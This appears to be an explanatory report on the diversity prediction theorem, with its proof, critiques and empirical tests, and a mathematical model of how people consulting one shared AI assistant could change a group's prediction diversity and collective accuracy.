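# The diversity prediction theorem and the risk that shared AI assistants make many people's ideas alike

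## The theorem and the concern about shared assistants

The diversity prediction theorem is an equation for the error of the average of several numerical estimates. That error depends on how far the individual estimates are from the truth and how widely they spread around their average. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, named the theorem in his book *The Difference* (2007) and used it to argue that groups predict better when their members think differently. The theorem is relevant to artificial intelligence because very many people now ask questions of the same few large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT. If people's answers move towards whatever the assistant suggests, a group may lose some of the variety that made its average accurate.

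The standard illustration of averaging is a competition at an English livestock show, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed 787 of the guesses and reported that the middle guess was within 1 per cent of the true weight. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, rechecked Galton's worksheets, corrected several slips, and found that the mean guess was 1,197 lb, exactly the ox's dressed weight.

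Most of the competitors were far less accurate than that. A quarter of them guessed 1,162 lb or less and a quarter guessed 1,236 lb or more, so at least half missed by 35 lb or more. The mean was accurate because the low guesses offset the high ones, and the theorem gives the exact size of that offset.

### Statement and proof

Let θ be the true value, let s_1 to s_n be the estimates of n people, and let c be the average of those estimates. Then

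(c − θ)² = (1/n)Σ(s_i − θ)² − (1/n)Σ(s_i − c)²

The left-hand side is the *collective error*, the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the true value. The first term on the right is the *average individual error*, the mean squared distance between the members' estimates and the true value. The last term is the *prediction diversity*, the variance of the members' estimates around the group's average, which doesn't depend on the true value. In words, collective error equals average individual error minus prediction diversity.

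The proof takes a few lines. Split each person's error into two parts, the distance from the person to the group average and the distance from the group average to the truth:

s_i − θ = (s_i − c) + (c − θ)

Square both sides:

(s_i − θ)² = (s_i − c)² + 2(s_i − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)²

Now average over all n people. The middle term vanishes, because c is the mean of the estimates and the distances s_i − c therefore add up to zero. What remains is

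(1/n)Σ(s_i − θ)² = (1/n)Σ(s_i − c)² + (c − θ)²

and moving the diversity term to the other side gives the theorem. The proof assumes nothing about who the people are, how they reached their numbers or whether they talked to one another. Since a variance cannot be negative, the group's average is never worse than its average member, and it is strictly better unless everybody gives the same number.

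Suppose that the truth is 100 and that four people estimate 70, 90, 110 and 150. Their average is 105.

| Estimate | Distance from the truth (100) | Squared | Distance from the average (105) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | −30 | 900 | −35 | 1,225 |
| 90 | −10 | 100 | −15 | 225 |
| 110 | +10 | 100 | +5 | 25 |
| 150 | +50 | 2,500 | +45 | 2,025 |
| **Mean** | +5 | **900** | 0 | **875** |

Average individual error is 900 and prediction diversity is 875, so collective error is the difference, 25. Calculating it directly gives the same result, since the average prediction is off by 5, and 5 squared is 25. The group does better than any of its members in this example, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

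Leaving out the estimate of 150, by far the least accurate of the four, makes the group's prediction worse. The remaining three people have a much lower average individual error, about 367, but their prediction diversity also drops, to about 267. Their average estimate is 90, so the collective error rises from 25 to 100. The estimate of 150 helped the group because it was too high, while the other three were too low on average.

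### Where the equation comes from

Krogh and Vedelsby derived the equation in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995), before it had its current name. They derived it for ensembles, which are sets of neural networks that learn the same task and whose outputs are combined into one. Their version can give some networks more weight than others, as long as the weights are positive and sum to one. They called the diversity term the "ambiguity" of the ensemble. Their remark closest to the concern about shared assistants is that a million identical networks carry no more information than one.

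Krogh and Vedelsby pointed out that we can compute the ambiguity term without knowing the right answer. The same is true of prediction diversity among people. Anyone who has the four estimates above can work out the figure of 875 without knowing that the truth is 100. This makes prediction diversity easy to measure, but it also means that we can't judge accuracy from the figure alone.

Their experiments show how hard it can be to use the equation to reduce error. They trained five networks to approximate a simple square wave and withheld a different part of the data from each to make the networks disagree. Withholding data makes each network somewhat worse, so the method helps only if disagreement grows by more than individual error does. In their published results, withholding 40 of the 200 examples gave the same ensemble error as withholding none, and they added that in other set-ups the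 curve of ensemble error against the amount of data withheld could take almost any form.

Page arrived at the result through the study of groups and organisations. In *Making the Difference*, an article he adapted from the book, Page (2007) tested it on seven published forecasts of the order in which American football teams would pick the top dozen players in the 2005 draft. The forecasters' squared errors ranged from 75 to 235 and averaged 137.3, prediction diversity was 102.9, and the error of the averaged forecast was 34.4. Page concluded from the form of the equation that diversity matters "just as much as individual ability". That conclusion needs care, because a more diverse group is sure to have a more accurate averaged forecast than another group only when both have the same average individual error.

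Page's lecture slides, *Leveraging Diversity*, also apply the theorem to Galton's contest, giving an average individual error of 2,956.0, a prediction diversity of 2,955.4 and a collective error of 0.6. The first two figures look too low, because Wallis cites a later calculation by the statistician Karl Pearson that put the standard deviation of the entries at 61.895 lb, which implies a variance of about 3,831. With either set of numbers, nearly all of the individual error cancelled out.

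The equation also holds for some measures of distance other than the squared difference. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, proves that it holds for a family of measures called Bregman divergences, and for no others. Each of these measures is based on a curve that bends upwards everywhere, and equals the vertical gap, at the estimate, between the curve and its tangent at the truth. The curve x² gives the squared difference. Absolute distance is not in the family, and with it the equation fails for the four estimates. Their absolute distances from the truth average 25, and so do their absolute distances from the group's average of 105. The equation would therefore give the group's average an error of zero, but its actual error is 5.

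### The concern

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that people who rely on the same models are coming to write, see the world and reason more alike. The paper, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026, is an opinion article that draws together other researchers' findings.

The argument starts with how developers make language models. A model learns the statistical regularities of a huge body of text that overrepresents some languages and outlooks, and training favours frequent, easily generalised patterns over rare ones. Developers then adjust the model using human ratings of its answers, which makes it more helpful but, according to the evidence that Sourati and colleagues review, makes its style less varied. The output tends to fall near the middle of the range of human expression,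 and they add that this middle leans towards the views of Western, educated and well-off people.

Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that schools, books and search engines have also made people more alike. But a reader has to absorb an argument from a book and adapt it, and different readers do so differently. An assistant supplies finished reasoning and wording, and users often accept a suggestion that seems good enough instead of composing their own. Some of the resulting text later becomes training data for new models, so the effect may reinforce itself. It may also reach people who never use an assistant. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati described to Grimmett a pressure to write and think like the people nearby, because that way comes to seem more credible.

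ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*.

The article's evidence bears on group accuracy less directly than its conclusion might suggest. Some of it concerns models that stand in for people. In one study that Sourati and colleagues describe, researchers gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, questionnaires on values 1,000 times, using a setting chosen to maximise variation, and its answers still varied much less than those of people from different cultures. In another, models given wisdom-of-crowds tasks produced uniform, idealised answers, whereas people's answers vary. Neither study measured how people's own estimates change after they consult a model. Some experiments come closer to that question by having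 people write with help from a model that researchers had built to favour one side of an issue. The participants' texts tended to follow the model's position, and their own opinions shifted in a survey afterwards. An ordinary assistant may influence people less, or less consistently in one direction.

Sourati and colleagues support their claim that groups need varied reasoning with Page's book and a 2004 result by Lu Hong and Page, which Page calls the "diversity trumps ability" theorem, rather than with the equation above. That theorem concerns teams whose members improve one another's solutions to a hard problem, and it holds under conditions about the problem's difficulty, the members' competence and variety, and the team's size. It can't be used to calculate how much accuracy a crowd of forecasters loses when its members become more alike, whereas the diversity prediction theorem can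 if someone measures both terms on its right-hand side. Both terms are likely to change, since a good assistant makes individual answers more accurate and also more alike. The group's average improves if individual error falls more than diversity does, and worsens if diversity falls more. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that more variety makes coordination and communication harder, and that some standardisation helps.

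An older computer model shows how a group can become less accurate when its members copy one another, even if copying looks sensible to each of them. In *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, Hong, Page and Riolo (2012) simulated people who used a list of attributes to predict whether an outcome would be good or bad. The model penalized them for each attribute they considered, so each person considered only some, and the group decided by majority vote. In one version everyone learned alone, while in another a person could meet somebody with a better record and adopt that person's whole method. Copying made the majority less accurate. Of the conditions tested, those that produced the most accurate groups also produced the least accurate individuals. The parallel with assistants is imperfect, because the simulated people copied one another and had no common outside adviser.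 But the temptation is similar. Each person gains by adopting a better predictor, even though the group becomes less accurate if too many adopt the same one.

How strongly an assistant can affect a group depends on at least two things. The *adoption rate*, x, is the fraction of the group that uses the assistant. A Pew Research Center survey described in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) found that 49 per cent of American adults use chatbots. In a group that mirrored the country, x would be about 0.49 if all the chatbot users used the same one. The *reliance weight*, w, is the share of a person's final answer that comes from the assistant, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (copied). Someone who first thinks 40, sees the assistant suggest 60 and settles on 45 has moved a quarter of the way, so w is 0.25.

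### Three things called diversity

Writers on this subject use "diversity" to mean the spread of estimates, the independence of errors or the variety of ideas. An assistant can change each by a different amount.

Spread of estimates is prediction diversity, the last term of the theorem. It describes one set of numbers on one question.

Whether errors are independent depends on how they behave over many questions. *Error correlation* is how far two people, or two models, err in the same direction on the same questions. It is easily confused with low prediction diversity, but a group can have either without the other. If all four people in the example had read the same misleading article, each estimate might have been 40 higher, giving 110, 130, 150 and 190. Prediction diversity would still be 875, but every estimate would be too high, and the collective error would rise from 25 to 2,025. If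 other common influences moved all four estimates together, up or down, on later questions, the errors would be strongly correlated while the estimates stayed as spread out as before. Conversely, four experts who answer 98, 99, 101 and 102 have a prediction diversity of only 2.5, yet their errors point in different directions and cancel completely.

Page's slides contain a formula that brings this out. It gives the collective error that one should expect over many repetitions:

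E[(c − θ)²] = B² + (1/n)Var + ((n − 1)/n)Cov

Here B is the group's average bias, Var is the average variance of a single member's estimates, and Cov is the average covariance between pairs of members, which is positive when they tend to be too high together and too low together. As the group grows, the Var term shrinks towards zero but the Cov term does not, so adding people averages out the errors they make separately but not the errors they share.

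A convenient measure of the damage is the *effective crowd size*, the number of independent people whose average would be as reliable as that of the actual, correlated group. If there is no bias, everyone is equally reliable, and each pair of members has the same error correlation ρ, Page's formula gives an effective crowd size of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n people. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred people have an effective crowd size of about 4.8, and ten thousand people still have one slightly below 5.

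Variety of ideas matters when people write stories or suggest new products. *Collective idea diversity* is how different a group's ideas or texts are from one another, and researchers usually measure it as the average dissimilarity of pairs. To compare two texts, they often turn each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and calculate how similar the two embeddings are. *Homogenisation* is a fall in diversity across people, which can happen even if each person's own work improves. For example, four people who each propose a use for an empty shop may all produce better proposals with an assistant's help, but three of them may now propose a café. There is no true value to compare these proposals with, so two of the three terms in the theorem have no obvious counterpart.

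## What the theorem proves and what it does not

For numerical estimates, where all three terms exist, the theorem is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any set of numbers, even numbers that nobody meant as estimates. If four people wear shoes of sizes 38, 40, 42 and 44, and we treat the sizes as forecasts for a day when the temperature reaches 20 degrees, the average squared error of the individual forecasts is 446 and the prediction diversity is 5. The average size is 41, and its squared error is 441, which equals 446 minus 5. Because the theorem holds for any numbers, no experiment could refute it, but it also doesn't explain why some groups are accurate and others are not.

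### Results that need independence

The theorem holds whether or not people judge independently of one another, as the physicists Nobre and Fontanari (2020) point out in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*. Many people believe that it requires independence. This belief probably comes from an older explanation of crowd accuracy, which does assume independence and treats individual errors as random noise that averaging removes. Writers often present that explanation next to Page's theorem, as the Wikipedia article *Wisdom of the crowd* did in neighbouring paragraphs in a version archived in 2014.

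The noise explanation assumes that everyone's estimate is right on average and that the errors are independent. If each error has a variance of σ², Page's formula for expected error then reduces to σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. The diversity prediction theorem holds for a group of any size, but it doesn't imply that a large group is likely to be accurate.

Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, also needs independence in its basic form. If each voter is more likely than not to be right and the votes are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that when a common cause, such as shared training, affects all the voters, the majority in a very large group is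 wrong as often as that cause pushes the voters' accuracy below one half. Suppose that voters are right 70 per cent of the time on four-fifths of the questions but only 20 per cent of the time on the rest, because they share a blind spot. Each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority of even a million such voters will be wrong on a fifth of the questions.

A group that averages its estimates can do better when its members' errors are negatively correlated than when they are independent. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) compared a crowd's expected squared error with that of a randomly drawn member, allowing for biased members and correlated judgments. It found that a crowd gains most over its members when their judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, so that one person tends to be too high when another is too low.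 For example, if two unbiased judges each have an error variance of 100, their average has a variance of 50 when their errors are independent and 25 when the correlation is −0.5.

### Why more diversity need not mean less error

The theorem doesn't prove that a group can reduce its error by becoming more diverse. The equation subtracts prediction diversity from average individual error, but changing people's estimates usually changes both. Similarly, a firm's profit equals its revenue minus its costs, but cutting costs may also reduce revenue.

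The first row has the four estimates from the previous section. The truth is still 100, and in each later row one person has changed their answer.

| Estimates | Average individual error | Prediction diversity | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 90, 110, 150 | 900 | 875 | 25 |
| 70, 90, 110, **130** | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| **50**, 90, 110, 150 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 0 |
| 70, 90, 110, **190** | 2,300 | 2,075 | 225 |

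Lowering the highest estimate to 130 would make the group less diverse, and lowering the lowest to 50 would make it more diverse, but either change would bring the average to exactly 100. Raising the highest estimate to 190 instead would more than double the diversity and make the collective error nine times as large.

A little calculus shows why diversity is a poor guide here. If one of n people changes their estimate s by a small amount, average individual error changes at the rate 2(s − θ)/n and prediction diversity at the rate 2(s − c)/n. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the rate at which collective error changes:

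2(s − θ)/n − 2(s − c)/n = 2(c − θ)/n

If the group's average is too high, anyone can improve it by lowering their own estimate a little. This is true whatever their estimate was, and whether the change moves them towards the rest of the group or away from it.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, makes the objection geometrically. Most of the paper concerns Hong and Page's separate theorem about problem solving, but an appendix treats the diversity prediction theorem as a case of Pythagoras's theorem. If we plot a group's estimates as a single point, with one dimension for each member, average individual error corresponds to the square on the longest side of a right-angled triangle, and prediction diversity and collective error correspond to the squares on the two shorter sides. We cannot work out the length of one short side from the other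 alone. For instance, if all four people in the first row of the table doubled their distance from the group's average of 105, prediction diversity would rise from 875 to 3,500 and collective error would stay at 25.

In Romaniega's example, there are two estimates of a true value of 0.5. When the estimates change from 0.35 and 0.75 to 0.45 and 1.20, prediction diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14, but the squared error of their average also rises, from 0.0025 to 0.1056. This happens because average individual error rises by more than diversity does, from 0.0425 to about 0.246.

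He also points out that accuracy and diversity are not symmetrical. Collective error can be anywhere between zero and average individual error, so making the members more accurate lowers the largest error the group can make. Diversity can never exceed average individual error, so a large enough increase in diversity raises that maximum.

Page himself has sometimes overlooked this. In a lecture that Romaniega quotes, he explained the "madness of crowds" by saying that a large collective error requires large average error and small diversity. But it requires only that average error be much larger than diversity, and both can be large. Page was more careful in a later book, *The Diversity Bonus*, where he advised against choosing the most diverse possible team of three students, because a team that diverse must also have a high average error.

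### Tests on guesses and forecasts

Only data can show whether diverse groups tend to be more accurate in practice, and José Fontanari of the University of São Paulo has tested this with several co-authors. Nobre and Fontanari asked science and engineering students at the university to guess three quantities.

| Task | Students | True value | Average guess | Error of the average | Students whom the average beat |
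|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candies in a jar | 105 | 636 | 531 | 16.5% | 70% |
| Length of a paper strip | 139 | 22.4 cm | 22.0 cm | 1.8% | 85% |
| Pages in a book | 139 | 784 | 561 | 28.4% | 63% |

Each experiment gives only one value for diversity and one for collective error, so Nobre and Fontanari created many smaller groups by drawing guesses at random from the full set. For the candies, they drew 10,000 groups at each of several sizes. They compared each group's spread, relative to its average, with the size of its error, relative to the true value. For groups of 10, 20, 40 and 60 students, the correlation was between −0.005 and 0.07. For the paper strip, it went from 0.28 in groups of 10 to −0.11 in groups of 60, and the results for the book were similar to those for the candies. If more diverse groups were reliably more accurate, the correlations would be strongly negative.

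The body of the paper shows that Nobre and Fontanari dispute an interpretation of the theorem, though the abstract presents their result as a disagreement with the theorem itself. The theorem is an identity, so no data can contradict it. Their groups were random samples of the guesses about the strip, and those guesses fit a bell-shaped distribution well. In random samples from such a distribution, the average and the spread are statistically independent, so a correlation near zero is roughly what random grouping would produce. The result doesn't show what would happen if a group became more or less diverse for another reason, such as its members consulting the same source.

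The candy experiment also showed that adding people who share a bias has limits. The average guess of five randomly chosen students had a 14 per cent chance of falling within 5 per cent of the true number, the highest chance for any group size. Groups of 20 or more were less likely to come that close than one student picked at random. This is because the average of a larger group tends to be closer to the average of all 105 guesses, which was 16.5 per cent too low.

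Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, avoided the problem of artificial groups by using real forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes. They took economists' forecasts of American gross domestic product between 1968 and 2019, with about 37 forecasters in a typical round. Groups that disagreed more tended to be somewhat less accurate. The correlation between spread and collective error was 0.31 in 205 rounds of forecasts for the current quarter, 0.25 in 203 rounds for two quarters ahead, and 0.14 in 196 rounds for four quarters ahead.

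This does not show that disagreement makes forecasts worse, because some quarters are harder to predict than others, and difficulty can both spread forecasters out and push their average away from the truth. Reia and Fontanari also replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who were independent and unbiased but had the same spread as the real ones. The correlation was still positive, between 0.37 and 0.44. We would expect this from the formula σ²/n, since for the same number of people, the average of widely scattered estimates is less reliable than the average of tightly clustered ones.

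In a larger set of 8,650 forecasting rounds covering ten economic indicators, the average forecast beat most of the forecasters in 66.8 per cent of rounds and all of them in 1.7 per cent. The simulated crowds beat most of their members in 99.8 per cent of rounds. Reia and Fontanari conclude that real forecasters are usually biased, and their statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased in 85 per cent of rounds. But the test assumes that forecasters are independent, so a recession that nobody foresaw would count as bias in that quarter. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2023) extended the analysis to 15,455 forecasting contests and again rejected the assumption that experts' estimates scatter evenly around the truth.

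Diversity looks more useful when researchers measure it by how correlated the errors are instead of how spread out the predictions are. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected probability forecasts from 15 language models and trained a simple statistical model to combine them. On 94 questions whose answers became known only after the language models' training data ended, he compared the weight each language model had received with the independence of its errors. The rank correlation was 0.48, whereas the correlation between weight and individual accuracy was −0.075. With only 15 models, 0.48 is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the evidence is only suggestive. Douven accepts the objection to Page's theorem and says that none of his claims depend on the theorem.

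### What the identity does guarantee

Defenders of the theorem can accept everything above and still make two claims for it. The first is that it guarantees the squared error of the group's average estimate is never larger than the average squared error of its members. That average is also the expected squared error of a member picked at random, so the guarantee is useful to someone who has several estimates and doesn't know whom to trust.

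The theorem guarantees that the average's squared error is no larger than the average squared error of the individuals, but most individuals can still be more accurate than the average. In one of the rounds that Reia and Fontanari examined, about 85 per cent of the 39 forecasters were, because four of the others were far off. Suppose, for example, that nine people correctly answer 100 and a tenth person says 200. The average is 110, so nine of the ten people beat it. Yet the average individual squared error is 1,000 and the collective squared error is only 100, because squaring makes the one large miss count heavily. Here the average is the better choice for avoiding a large miss, but picking one person at random gives a better chance of being exactly right.

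Davis-Stober and colleagues found that the advantage of crowds extends well beyond this simple comparison. They concluded that a suitably weighted average is almost always better than trying to pick the best member, even if the members are biased, unless one can identify the best member with certainty. They also reanalysed a sports betting study in which the bettors made biased predictions, and found that the crowd was not especially accurate but was still more accurate than its individual members.

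The other claim, which Richard Pettigrew makes in *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I*, is that when two groups have the same average individual error, the more diverse group has the more accurate average. If four people all answer 130 when the truth is 100, their average individual error is 900, the same as for the people who answered 70, 90, 110 and 150. But the unanimous group's collective error is 900, while the varied group's is 25. The difference of 875 is the varied group's prediction diversity.

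Machine learning experiments show how the identity can help and how it can mislead. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, trained groups of decision trees to predict house prices in California. As they added trees of the same kind, the quality of the individual trees stayed constant and diversity rose, so diversity accounted for all the improvement. When they kept the number of trees at ten and made each tree more complex, both individual quality and diversity changed. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, groups of small neural networks were more diverse than groups of larger ones, but the groups of larger networks predicted better because their members were more accurate.

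An assistant that leaves people's average accuracy unchanged would resemble the experiment with added trees, and any fall in prediction diversity would increase collective error by the same amount. If an assistant reduces diversity but also makes individuals more accurate, a researcher needs the true answers to measure average individual error, and could use them to calculate collective error directly. The identity still shows how much of the change in collective error comes from individual accuracy and how much from diversity.

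### Squared error, probabilities and medians

The guarantee about averages also depends on how we measure error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, made this objection in his 2007 post "The Error of Crowds". As *[SEQ RERUN] The Error of Crowds* summarises it, averaging reduces squared error only because squared error is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards and larger misses count disproportionately more. With a concave measure, whose graph flattens out, averaging can increase the error.

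Suppose the truth is 100 and four people answer 101, 104, 109 and 116. If the penalty is the square root of the error, their penalties are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.5. The penalty for their average answer, 107.5, is higher, at about 2.74. With squared error, the penalty for the average answer is 56.25, well below the individual average of 88.5. All four answers are too high. When errors fall on both sides of the truth, averaging can still reduce the square-root penalty, because the errors partly cancel and that penalty drops sharply near zero.

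Yudkowsky objected to using the equation as an argument for moving one's opinion towards everyone else's. He argued that nobody facing a concave penalty would refuse to hear other people's reasons, so the value of discussion can't come from the arithmetic of averaging. This is a good argument against treating the theorem as advice about how to think. The theorem still accounts for squared error, but anyone who uses it that way should have a reason to care about squared error. In a contest that rewards only very close guesses, a single random guess can do better than the average of a large group, as in the jar of candies example.

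Pettigrew's post shows how far the results extend beyond squared error. The average beats a randomly chosen member under any strictly convex measure of error, meaning one whose graph curves upwards everywhere. The exact equation holds only for the Bregman divergences from the previous section. It requires that the point with the smallest average distance from a set of estimates always be their mean, and only Bregman divergences have that property.

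The original equation applies unchanged to probability forecasts. Researchers often judge these by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If three people give probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to an event that then happens, their average Brier score is about 0.117, their prediction diversity is about 0.027, and the Brier score of their average forecast, 0.7, is 0.09.

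We can apply the same calculation to Douven's 15 language models. On his main set of 208 questions, their individual Brier scores averaged about 0.342, and their averaged forecast scored 0.266. The difference of about 0.076 is the prediction diversity, apart from a small discrepancy due to missing answers. Averaging the forecasts therefore removed roughly a fifth of the models' average error, but answering 50 per cent to every question would have scored 0.25, which is better than the averaged forecast.

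A different score may require a different kind of average. Wood and colleagues show that if we score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, the exact decomposition requires a geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities, instead of adding them, and then rescales the result.

The median does not fit the squared-error equation. If we use the median m in place of the mean c, the middle term in the proof no longer vanishes:

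(1/n)Σ(s_i − θ)² = (1/n)Σ(s_i − m)² + (m − θ)² + 2(c − m)(m − θ)

If the estimates are again 70, 90, 110 and 150 but the truth is 120, the average individual error is 1,100. The median is 100, and the average squared distance from it is 900. Subtracting gives 200, but the median's squared error is 400, so the equation doesn't hold for the median. The median can even do worse than a randomly chosen member does on average. If three people answer 90, 90 and 120 and the truth is 120, the median has a squared error of 900, while the average individual error is 600. Switching to absolute distance doesn't restore the equation, although the median is then the natural way to combine estimates.

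The median can still be a good choice. Galton used it to estimate the ox's weight, and Siqueira Neto and Fontanari found that it had advantages over the mean for economic forecasts. With Douven's language models, the mean did better on the 94 later questions, scoring 0.313 to the median's 0.343. Which is more accurate depends on the data, but if a study reports only medians, readers can't use the theorem to calculate how much of the group's accuracy came from diversity.

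Majority votes raise a similar difficulty, because the same disagreement can help or hurt depending on which answer is correct. Suppose two of three people vote yes and one votes no. If yes is correct, the majority is right, while a randomly chosen member has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. If no is correct, the majority is wrong, while a randomly chosen member has a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Wood and colleagues prove that when each answer counts only as right or wrong, no measure of disagreement can give the difference between a group's error and its members' average error unless it depends on the correct answer.

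## A mathematical model of many people consulting one assistant

Consulting an assistant changes people's accuracy and diversity together, and a simple model shows by how much. The calculations below are this report's own unless otherwise cited.

Suppose that n people make their own estimates, s_1 to s_n, and then all see the same answer, m, from one assistant. Each person moves part of the way towards it. How far they move is the reliance weight, w:

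new estimate = (1 − w)s_i + wm

The group's average moves by the same rule:

new average = (1 − w)c + wm

Subtracting the new average from a new estimate cancels m and leaves (1 − w)(s_i − c), so each person's distance from the group's average shrinks to 1 − w times its old value. Prediction diversity is the mean of the squares of those distances, so it falls to (1 − w)² times its old value. This factor depends only on w, not on how accurate m is.

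The table applies this to the four estimates from the earlier sections. The truth is 100 and w is 0.5, so everyone moves halfway to the assistant's answer.

| | Estimates | Average | Average individual error | Prediction diversity | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70, 90, 110, 150 | 105 | 900 | 875 | 25 |
| m = 80 | 75, 85, 95, 115 | 92.5 | 275 | 218.75 | 56.25 |
| m = 96 | 83, 93, 103, 123 | 100.5 | 219 | 218.75 | 0.25 |

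Both assistants remove three-quarters of the group's diversity. One of them more than doubles the collective error and the other almost eliminates it. The theorem therefore measures how much diversity the group has lost, but the harm depends on the assistant's error relative to the group's. The new error of the average is

(1 − w)(c − θ) + w(m − θ)

This group's average is 5 too high. With w at 0.5, the assistant improves the average if m is between 85 and 105, and an m of 95 makes it exactly right. Because the group was already too high, an answer of 86 improves the average despite being 14 too low, while an answer of 106, only 6 too high, makes it worse. If people rely on the assistant less, its answer can be lower and still improve the average. At a w of 0.1, any answer between 5 and 105 does so. If everyone copies the assistant outright, its answer has to be more accurate than the group's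 average was, so it must be between 95 and 105.

The assistant that answers 80 would look like a success in a study of individuals, because three of the four people end up closer to the truth and average individual error falls by more than two-thirds. Galton's ox is an extreme case because the mean guess was exactly right, so any assistant with a wrong answer would have made the mean worse. If every visitor had moved halfway towards an answer 10 lb too low, the mean would have been 5 lb off, while the average squared error of the individual guesses would have fallen from about 3,831 to about 983.

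A w of about one half is realistic for some tasks. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which 69 participants made a first forecast and then saw a recommendation. They moved 0.41 of the distance towards a personal AI's recommendation and 0.44 of the distance towards a human expert's. Another way of fitting the data gave the personal AI a weight of 0.55, with a wide uncertainty range (0.36 to 0.70). If everyone in a group had a weight between 0.41 and 0.55, the group would lose between 65 and 80 per cent of its prediction diversity.

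### When only some people use the assistant

Now suppose that a fraction x of a large group uses the assistant, and that users and non-users had the same average and the same spread beforehand. Call the unaided diversity V. The non-users still have a diversity of V, the users' diversity has fallen to (1 − w)²V, and the two averages are now w(m − c) apart. The diversity of the whole group is the weighted average of the diversity within each part, plus a term for the gap between them:

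V[(1 − x) + x(1 − w)²] + x(1 − x)w²(m − c)²

The gap term is zero when nobody uses the assistant and again when everybody does. In between, it can be large enough to make the group more diverse than it was. Diversity rises at first if

(m − c)² > V(2 − w)/w

With w at 0.5, this means that m must be more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the group's average. Diversity then peaks at an adoption rate of

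x = ½[1 − V(2 − w) / (w(m − c)²)]

which is always below one half. The next table assumes a large group in which the four original estimates are equally common, with w still at 0.5. It compares the assistant that answers 80 with one that answers 185.

| Adoption rate | Diversity, m = 80 | Collective error, m = 80 | Diversity, m = 185 | Collective error, m = 185 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 875 | 25 | 875 | 25 |
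| 0.25 | 740 | 3.5 | 1,011 | 225 |
| 0.5 | 586 | 1.6 | 947 | 625 |
| 0.75 | 412 | 19 | 683 | 1,225 |
| 1 | 219 | 56 | 219 | 2,025 |

When the assistant answers 185 and half the people use it, diversity is higher than it was with no assistant, because the users' answers cluster far from everyone else's. The collective error, however, is already 25 times as large as it was with no assistant. A researcher who checked only for a fall in diversity would find nothing wrong until adoption passed about 59 per cent.

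The assistant that answers 80 makes the group's average worse if everyone uses it but better if half do. The average is (1 − xw)c + xwm, so the assistant's effect on it depends on xw. Without the assistant, the group's average is 5 too high. The assistant's answer is 20 too low, so the two errors cancel when xw is 0.2. If everyone uses the assistant, xw is 0.5 and the average falls below the true value.

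Different combinations of x and w can produce the same average but different amounts of diversity. Diversity is 586 if half the group has a w of 0.5, and 492 if the whole group has a w of 0.25. The collective error is about 1.6 in both cases.

### When some people rely on it more than others

If each person has their own reliance weight, w_i, the new average is

(1 − w̄)c + w̄m − Cov(w, s)

where w̄ is the average weight and Cov(w, s) is the covariance between people's weights and their original estimates. The covariance is positive if people with high estimates rely on the assistant more. In that case the average ends up lower than it would have if everyone had the same weight.

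It may seem best for the least accurate people to rely on the assistant most. Suppose each person's weight is proportional to how far off they were. The person who said 150 has a weight of 1 and copies the assistant outright, the person who said 70 has a weight of 0.6, and the two who were off by 10 each have a weight of 0.2. The average weight is still 0.5.

With the good assistant, which answers 96, the estimates become 85.6, 91.2, 107.2 and 96. Average individual error falls to about 88, compared with 219 with equal weights. But the group's average is now 95, so the collective error is 25, the same as with no assistant. With the assistant that answers 80, the average falls to 87 and the collective error rises to 169, three times as much as with equal weights. The estimate of 150 was poor, but it offset the low estimates of others, and the assistant has now removed it.

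The result would be different if the least accurate person were the source of the group's error. If four people say 95, 100, 105 and 160, their average is 115. If only the person who said 160 adopts an assistant's answer of 100, the average falls to 100. So whether the group benefits when its least accurate members rely most on the assistant depends on whether their errors offset other people's or add to them, which nobody can know without the true answer.

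*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) provides some evidence on who relies more on AI. In an experiment it describes, people looked at 160 photographs and estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21. Participants who were 30 points more confident in their own judgment, on a scale of 0 to 100, gave the AI's recommendation about 0.08 less weight. Those who rated the AI's accuracy 20 points higher gave its recommendation about 0.07 more weight. These differences are modest, and they concern people's confidence, which doesn't necessarily match their accuracy.

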